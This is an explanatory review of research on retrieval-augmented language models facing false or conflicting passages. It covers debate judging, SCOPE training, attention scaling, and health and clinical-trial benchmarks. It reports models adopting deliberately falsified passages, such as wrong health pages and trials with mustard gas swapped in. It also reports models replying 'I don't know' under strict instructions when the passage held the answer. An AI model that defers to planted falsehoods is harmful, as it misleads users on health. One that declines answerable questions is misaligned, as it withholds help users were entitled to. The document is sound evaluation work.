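A model can also reason in writing about a passage before it answers. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, had copies of the same model debate whether a passage was trustworthy. The defender read the passage and argued for its answer. The critic saw only the question and argued for the model's own prior answer. A judge read the exchange of up to six rounds and ruled the passage reasonable or unreasonable.

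If the judge accepts the passage, the system gives the passage's answer. If the judge rejects it, the system gives the prior answer when the model's confidence in that answer is at least 0.90, and abstains otherwise. At least 88% of the answers that passed this threshold were facts that the model recalled in 85% or more of repeated samples, so high confidence was a fair sign that the model knew the answer.

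Zhou and colleagues calculated confidence by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens when these were available. They weren't available for Claude, so the researchers sampled 16 replies and used the share that matched its main answer. The two measures can give different results for the same model. In the bridge example, "19" and "31" each have a probability of 0.9, so 1931 averages 0.9 and just passes. But the model gives 1931 in only 80 of 100 replies, so it fails by the sampling measure and the system would abstain.

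The test used 600 *ClashEval* questions, half with correct passages and half with altered ones. The table compares the debate with an ordinary prompt that included four worked examples.

| Model | Correct passage, ordinary prompt | Correct passage, debate | Altered passage, ordinary prompt | Altered passage, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 9.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 94.7% | 42.3% | 54.5% |
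| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% | 95.3% | 16.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 95.0% | 9.7% | 28.4% |

Sonnet, the strongest model in its class at the time, lost more on correct passages than it gained on altered ones. The other four models gained overall, though the gains may be slightly inflated. Zhou and colleagues split the altered passages into groups of 60, and most methods' scores are whole numbers of questions out of 60. For four of the five models, the debate's scores instead fit groups of 54 to 60, which suggests that the scores leave out some questions, perhaps because the system abstained on them. GPT-4o also scored higher with the debate than from memory alone (54.5% against 50.0%), which would be hard to explain if abstentions counted as wrong.

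Longer debates make the judge trust the passage more. In a simpler version without the confidence check, GPT-4o was right on 70% of correct passages and 57% of altered ones after one round, and on 96% and 45% after five. Most of the accuracy lost in longer debates was on passages with small alterations, which a defender can make sound plausible. Changing the number of rounds therefore adjusts how much the judge trusts the passage, but that number has no known relation to how reliable the passages are.

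The method can work with text alone, so it suits commercial models, but it is slow. A five-round debate with Llama models over the 600 questions took about seven hours on three high-end processors, or about 42 seconds per question. The method also has no way to use an outside rating. The judge's verdict is yes or no, so a passage it finds barely acceptable has the same effect as one it finds excellent.

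### Training on helpful and harmful context together

Developers who can change a model's weights could train it to resist false passages, but it might learn to resist all passages. The MIST benchmark, introduced in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026), would detect this. It has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added context, a hint towards a wrong answer, a hint towards the right answer, and irrelevant text. The hints look like search results, forum replies, lecture notes or answer keys.

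A misleading hint turned a correct answer into a wrong one 10.5% of the time for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 24.6% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and about 50% for the smallest Qwen models. Many of the questions involve mathematics or reasoning, which a strong model can check for itself, but it can't check a disputed date that way.

Their training method, SCOPE, starts from a model's own failures. It collects questions that the model answers correctly alone and wrongly with a misleading hint, and keeps both full responses. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another:

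$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+\mid z)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(r^-\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^-\mid z)}\right)$$

Here, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the untrained copy, $z$ is the prompt, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the correct and wrong responses. $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison with the untrained copy counts. The loss falls as the model makes the correct response more likely relative to the wrong one. SCOPE uses each pair of responses with all four versions of the question, in equal proportions, instead of only the misleading version.

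| Model and method | No context | Misleading | Correct context | Correct answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| with a warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| with DPO on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| with SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
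| with a warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| with DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| with SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

The harm from training on misleading hints alone was clearest in Llama, which scored 22 points lower when the context was correct and did worse with a correct hint than with none. SCOPE avoided that loss. Compared with a simple warning in the prompt, it lowered both models' rates of being misled by only two points or less, but the warning slightly lowered accuracy on correct context.

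SCOPE rewards the same response in all four versions, and the model can answer the questions alone, so it could do well in training by ignoring the context and answering from memory. The results are partial evidence against this, since the trained models used good context almost as much as before. Correct hints raised Llama's accuracy over no context by 9.0 points before SCOPE training and by 8.0 points after it. For Qwen, the gain fell from 3.6 points to 3.1.

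SCOPE adds no computation when the model answers, but it requires access to the model's weights, and Sun and colleagues trained only two small models. None of the training examples state how reliable the hint is, so the method may make a model better at spotting a wrong hint without making it any better at following a note that a passage is 30% reliable.

### Turning attention away from low-rated passages

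*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a credibility score for each passage. In selected attention heads, it multiplies the attention to each passage by that passage's rescaled score, then readjusts the weights so that they add up to 1.

To find the heads, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with a known false passage and blocked that passage from one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much this lowered the probability of the wrong answer, and used another 100 questions to decide how many to include. When they instead changed every head in Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the TriviaQA questions fell from 64.4% to 51.5%.

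In the main test, each prompt contained four passages retrieved from Wikipedia and one false passage written by GPT-3.5. The table shows exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA when the ratings were perfect, with 10 for each real passage and 1 for the false one.

| Model | No passages | Four real passages | False passage added | Ratings written in the prompt | Attention scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
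| Qwen1.5-7B | 28.0% | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.4% | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 64.4% |

The column for ratings in the prompt comes close to testing obedience, because these models had to act on a stated credibility rating. Llama-3 did so fairly well, Qwen hardly responded, and Llama-2 did worse than with no ratings. Scaling the attention made the ratings effective without the model having to interpret them.

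Perfect ratings make the task easy, because a system could use them to delete the false passage. The second column shows how well that would work. When GPT-3.5 supplied the ratings, deletion became riskier and scaling had a clearer advantage. Llama-3 scored 62.2% with scaling, 57.7% when the software deleted passages below a cut-off, and 49.5% with the ratings in the prompt.

The ratings are less graded than they look. Before using them, the method rescales them within each prompt:

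$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

The lowest-rated passage always gets 0 and the highest always gets 1, so two passages rated 30% and 90% are treated the same as two rated 89% and 90%. In both cases, the selected heads ignore the lower-rated passage. This would be harmful if both passages were correct and the lower-rated one contained the answer, but Deng and colleagues' main tests don't cover that situation. With a single passage, as in the bridge example, the formula divides zero by zero. Multiplying the attention by the original rating instead would give a passage rated 30% some effect, though 30% of the attention wouldn't necessarily move the answer 30% as far.

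### A graded certainty or a choice of side

The methods differ most in what they accept as evidence about a passage's reliability and in who has to supply it.

| Method | Reliability input | Who supplies it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Regime Routing | none | nobody | picks a side for each token, with strength set by disagreement |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | 0.3 or 0.9 for all passages | the developer, with the user's instruction selecting one | graded push towards one source |
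| Trust prior | share of correct passages | the operator | graded shift in probability, then one answer or none |
| Debate | reasonable or unreasonable | another copy of the model | picks a side or abstains |
| SCOPE | none | nobody | the model learns its own response |
| Scaled attention | a score for each passage | an outside rater or model | graded only relative to the other passages |

Only the trust prior treats its input as a probability and specifies how much a change in that probability should matter. It is also the easiest method to adapt to certainty notes. Pham and Tran used one value of $\pi$ for a whole collection, but the same formula could take 0.30 for one passage and 0.90 for the next. Each value would have to describe the source before anyone considers the particular claim, because the selector already accounts for the model's knowledge.

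Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower obedience error, because a model that always gives the more likely answer scores well on accuracy but doesn't match the target probabilities. A fair test would measure the system's internal probabilities before it chooses an answer, and would repeat the question with certainty notes ranging from 0% to 100%. Pham and Tran's selector produces such probabilities, and Intent-Guided Decoding could be run with a different trust level for each note.

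Such a test would still need accurate certainty figures, and none of these methods produces them from scratch. For a fixed collection, an operator can estimate the share of correct passages by checking a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled passages are correct, the true share is probably between about 21% and 39%. That estimate would have been precise enough for Pham and Tran's mixed questions, where the Qwen system scored nearly the same at settings from 0.1 to 0.5. The share is harder to estimate for open web search, because the mix of pages changes with every question.

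## When is following the passage right, and what does misplaced trust cost?

A model should follow a passage when the user wants to know what the passage says, or when the passage is more likely to be right than the model's memory. In other cases, trusting it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) found that one wrong web page cut six open models' average accuracy on health questions from 82% to 43%, while one correct page raised it only to 92%.

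### Why a model should defer to its documents

Retrieval exists to supply facts that a model's weights lack. Some of these facts are private. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), a doctor asks what medications a patient took home after knee surgery, which only the patient's records can answer. Other facts are newer than the model's training data, like the ninth food allergen on US labels, or correct a mistake that was common in that data. A model that overrides its documents defeats the purpose of retrieving them, and the user may not notice, because an answer from memory looks the same as one from the documents.

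Sometimes a model should repeat a claim even if it is false. A lawyer may need to know what a witness statement says, whether or not the witness was lying, and a novelist may want answers that fit an invented world.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of faithfulness, with about 4,900 questions in three tasks. Every prompt includes the instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

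In the first task, GPT-4o has edited the answer out of the passage. One question asks whether more people in Dallas commuted by carpool or by public transport in 2009, but the passage gives those figures only for 2015. The model should reply "unknown". In the second task, two documents give different answers, such as two names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*, and the model should reply "conflict". The third task uses school science questions with invented passages that support a wrong option. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage says that wood is magnetic. The benchmark counts "wood is magnetic" as the correct answer.

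GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When given an invented passage supporting a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a sample of the questions. Some of the passages were unclear, since only 69% contained the exact wording of the false answer, but Ming and colleagues still found a large gap for most models on that 69%.

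The table shows how often some of the 18 models gave the required reply in the other two tasks. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | "Unknown" when the answer is missing | "Conflict" when documents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.4% | 14.4% |
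| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the first task's questions correctly with the original passages, so it could read them well enough. Its low score is partly due to wording, because the score rose to 25.3% when other phrases such as "no information" also counted.

On ordinary passages without conflicts, telling the model to look out for conflicts lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

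### When the user wants the truth

On one view, a retrieved passage is a means of finding the truth, and a model that knows the passage is wrong should say so. Someone who asks why a branch floats normally wants to know the real reason. "Wood is magnetic" is the correct reply to *FaithEval*'s prompt, but it would mislead a child using a search assistant for homework.

Researchers score the same behaviour in opposite ways depending on whether they want answers to match the passage or the facts. Han and colleagues told their models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", which is close to *FaithEval*'s instruction, but they marked the answers against the medical facts. Given only a false page, a model that followed this instruction perfectly would score 0% under their rule and 100% under *FaithEval*'s. A developer who chooses a model by one of these scores could easily pick the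 wrong one for the job.

### Letting the user choose the source

The instruction can determine which view applies. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with three instructions. Context-Exclusive tells the model to use only the passages, Context-First to use its memory only if the passages don't help, and Memory-First to use the passages only if it is unsure. The table applies these instructions to the bridge question for a model that is sure of year A.

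| Instruction | Passage gives year A | Passage gives year B | Passage is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Exclusive | year A | year B | "I don't know" |
| Context-First | year A | year B | year A |
| Memory-First | year A | year A | year A |

Wu and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave credit for a question only if the model was right in all nine cases. No model scored above 50%, and the smaller Llama scored close to zero on some tests. This measure is harsh, because a model that was right 92% of the time in each case would score only about 47% if its errors were independent.

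HotpotQA is a set of questions that combine several facts. When a passage contradicted the model's memory on these questions, the Context-Exclusive instruction lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points in the Llama models but raised it by nearly 20 in the Qwen models, compared with the other two instructions. A prompt that makes one model stick to its documents may therefore fail with another.

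The same instruction also made models too cautious. When a passage agreed with what the smaller Qwen model had learned in training, accuracy was up to 12 points lower under Context-Exclusive than under the looser instructions. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that a model got wrong only under Context-Exclusive and found that 52% to 98% of these errors, depending on the model and data set, were "I don't know", although a passage in the prompt contained the answer.

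Newer commercial models, such as GPT-5.5, switched sources on command much more reliably in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

### Who sets the certainty?

A stated certainty allows a compromise between deferring to a passage and resisting it, because it sets how far the model should move toward the passage's answer. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to vaping being harmful and is given a page claiming it is harmless. If a note gives the page a 30% chance of being reliable, the interpolation target for "harmless" is about 0.34, and the model should still say that vaping is harmful. If the note gives a 90% chance, the target is about 0.91, and an obedient model will tell the user that vaping is harmless.

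Nobody who cares about the user's health would want the second answer, but the model followed the note correctly, so the fault lies with whoever wrote "90%". Stating a certainty therefore shifts much of the dispute from the model to the person or program that sets the figure.

That is still an improvement, because people can audit a figure more easily than a model's judgment. If a company samples a hundred passages marked 90% and finds only sixty are right, it knows its ratings are too high. The figure should come from someone other than the page's author, who has a reason to overrate the page, so software shouldn't copy a page's own claim to be "verified" into the certainty note.

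A certainty figure also can't indicate whether the user is asking about the document or about the world, so a system needs to account for the question's purpose as well as the source's reliability.

### The cost of one wrong health page

Health questions are a case where the passage can be wrong and the user needs the truth. Han and colleagues tested six open models on HealthContradict, a data set of 920 items. Each item has a yes/no health question, a web page that supports the correct answer, and another that contradicts it. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers compared their probabilities of "yes" and "no" under five conditions.

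The table gives averages over the six models. The last column is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 45.6 points |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 82.5% | 8.4 points |
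| Wrong page, then correct page | 71.4% | 16.8 points |

When given only a wrong page, the models did worse than chance and remained confident. Every model lost accuracy. Even Meditron3-8B, which has extra medical training, fell from 83% to 43%. In an example from *HealthContradict* (2025), which introduced the data, Meditron3-8B and a general Llama model were unsure whether coffee can help people lose weight. Both moved towards the wrong answer after reading the wrong page.

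On average, a correct page gained about 9 points over no page, and a wrong one lost about 40. If a system retrieves one page per question, at least 81% of the pages must therefore be correct for it to match the models' performance without retrieval. The threshold would be lower for questions the models know less about, such as those in *ClashEval*.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the prompt, which told the models to use the page. The test shows what can happen when a developer combines that common instruction with a bad source, but the same models might do better if asked for the truth. The sample is also narrow, since the 920 items cover only 81 different questions and the pages date from 2012 to 2019.

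### The same two pages in a different order

When a prompt contains both pages, their order should not change a model's answer, because the evidence is the same. In Han and colleagues' test, reversing the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first. The advantage ranged from 2 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance, to 19 points for Phi-4.

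When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B was almost completely certain of "yes" if the correct page came first and of "no" if the wrong page came first. The pages don't quite contradict each other, since one recommends exercise for people with poor cholesterol numbers and the other says it doesn't lower cholesterol *directly*. That ambiguity is a reason to be less certain in either order.

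Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage for the first passage in their multiple-choice test. Han and colleagues also put the pages after the question, which made the first page the closest to the question, so their result can't separate the two effects either.

A common safeguard is to answer only when the model is confident, but this failed when the only page in the prompt was wrong. Restricting the models to the quarter of questions on which they were most confident lowered their accuracy by 2 points, because they were often most confident when they were wrong.

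Han and colleagues then trained a detector to predict confident errors and combined its score with the model's confidence. Compared with confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the most trusted quarter of questions by 33 points when the model saw only the wrong page, and by 14 points when the wrong page came first. But they trained a separate detector for each condition, and in real use nobody knows in advance that the only page is wrong. The detector also used a numerical representation of the question. The 920 items covered only 81 questions, so an ordinary random split would put the same questions in the training and test sets, and the detector may have partly learned which questions a model tends to get wrong.

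### False clinical trials

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested much less plausible evidence. They started with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each paired with reports of the relevant clinical trials. GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, in one altered report, patients start "ladder" on the day of an HIV test.

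Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Without the reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacement treatments than for the original ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the trials supported for the original treatment, even when the replacement was a bowling ball or mustard gas.

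A sceptical instruction told the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they seemed implausible. Each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Up to 80% of replies about toxic substances gave no sign that anything was odd. One model wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV therapy, but another wrote that "SIM card" might mean some kind of flat, absorbable material.

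These replies are more defensible than they first appear, because the models were asked what the given studies show, and the studies report a benefit. So Mo and colleagues don't claim that a model should always reject such evidence. But a pharmacist summarising a trial in which patients improved on mustard gas would also say that something was wrong with the trial. The models could have done this when the test allowed free-form answers, but they rarely did.

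Deference to the reports doesn't explain every failure either. In one case, GPT-5-mini had no reports and still wrote that patients improved about as much with sarin, a nerve agent, as with support for managing their own illness.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the second, the model answered from memory and then saw that answer next to the reports, much like the prior reminders in Shayegh and colleagues' strategy. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. Reminding a model of its own answer may therefore have little effect when the evidence is several pages of formal scientific prose. Mo and colleagues think a solution probably requires changes to training.

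These medical studies counted wrong answers on tests; none followed patients or measured harm. Harm in practice would depend on how often systems retrieve such pages and whether anyone checks the replies.

### When the passage doesn't answer the question

A passage can also do harm by making a model answer too often. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

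Much of that fall is desirable, because many of the passages did contain the answer. Gemini's 100% may also reflect the prompt more than the model's own knowledge, since the standard prompt told models to answer only from the search results. The clearer evidence comes from insufficient passages, where all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemma did worst, with the sharp rise in wrong answers that Rashtchian and Juan reported.

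*I Don't Know* found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its plain retrieval system gave the only three overconfident answers in the test, two when the passage was incomplete and one when it was irrelevant. Versions with instructions about certainty declined to answer in the two cases with incomplete passages.

Declining every time a passage is insufficient would be too strict, because the stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had already learned the answer, sometimes the passage supplied a missing piece, and on yes/no questions they could be right by chance.

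Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, whether a second model judged the passage sufficient and how confident the answering model was. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. This raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. It gave no benefit for Gemma on one difficult set, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time. Training open models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and they still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

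Another option is to search again. In a system that Google introduced in June 2026, a checking model compares the retrieved text and a draft answer with the original request. In the example of the knee patient, the doctor also asks about allergic reactions. The first search finds the medications and diet but nothing on allergies, so the checker triggers a second search for "rashes" or "adverse events". Rashtchian and Juan report accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. The system also plans its searches and rewrites the queries, so the gain can't be attributed to the sufficiency check alone. The check also looks only for missing information, so a false page with a complete answer would not trigger another search.

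### What a builder can check

These studies suggest several checks that a builder could run before releasing a retrieval system. The checks are inferences from the results, and no study tested them as a set. For each check, the builder first has to decide what the right reply would be.

The most basic check is to ask the model the same questions with and without the passage. In a test of 200 questions whose answers the builder knows, the passages might correct 30 wrong answers and spoil 10 right ones. Retrieval would then help overall, and the builder could use the 10 spoiled answers to find which sources need checking. If the passages spoil more answers than they correct, the builder should improve the collection or limit retrieval to questions the model can't answer alone.

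To test obedience to a stated certainty, the builder can keep the passage fixed and change only the note, from 0% to 100% in several steps. In the bridge example, the model gives year B in 10 of 100 replies from memory and in about 99 of 100 when it fully trusts the passage. If it is obedient, it should give year B in about 19 of 100 replies at 10% certainty (0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 10) and 90 of 100 at 90% (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10). Fifty replies at each level would be enough to reveal a difference that large. At 0%, the replies should match those without the passage. A model that always gives the likelier year will instead switch abruptly at around 41%, which is fine if users need only one answer. If changing the note hardly affects the replies, the software should weigh the two answers itself or leave out passages with low ratings.

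When a prompt contains several passages, the builder can also reverse their order and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer is a good candidate for a second search or human review, although an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

Two more checks involve editing a passage. Deleting the sentence that contains the answer tests whether the model reports that the answer is missing from the documents. For a medical system, replacing a drug's name with "toaster" tests whether the model warns the user about evidence that no doctor would accept.
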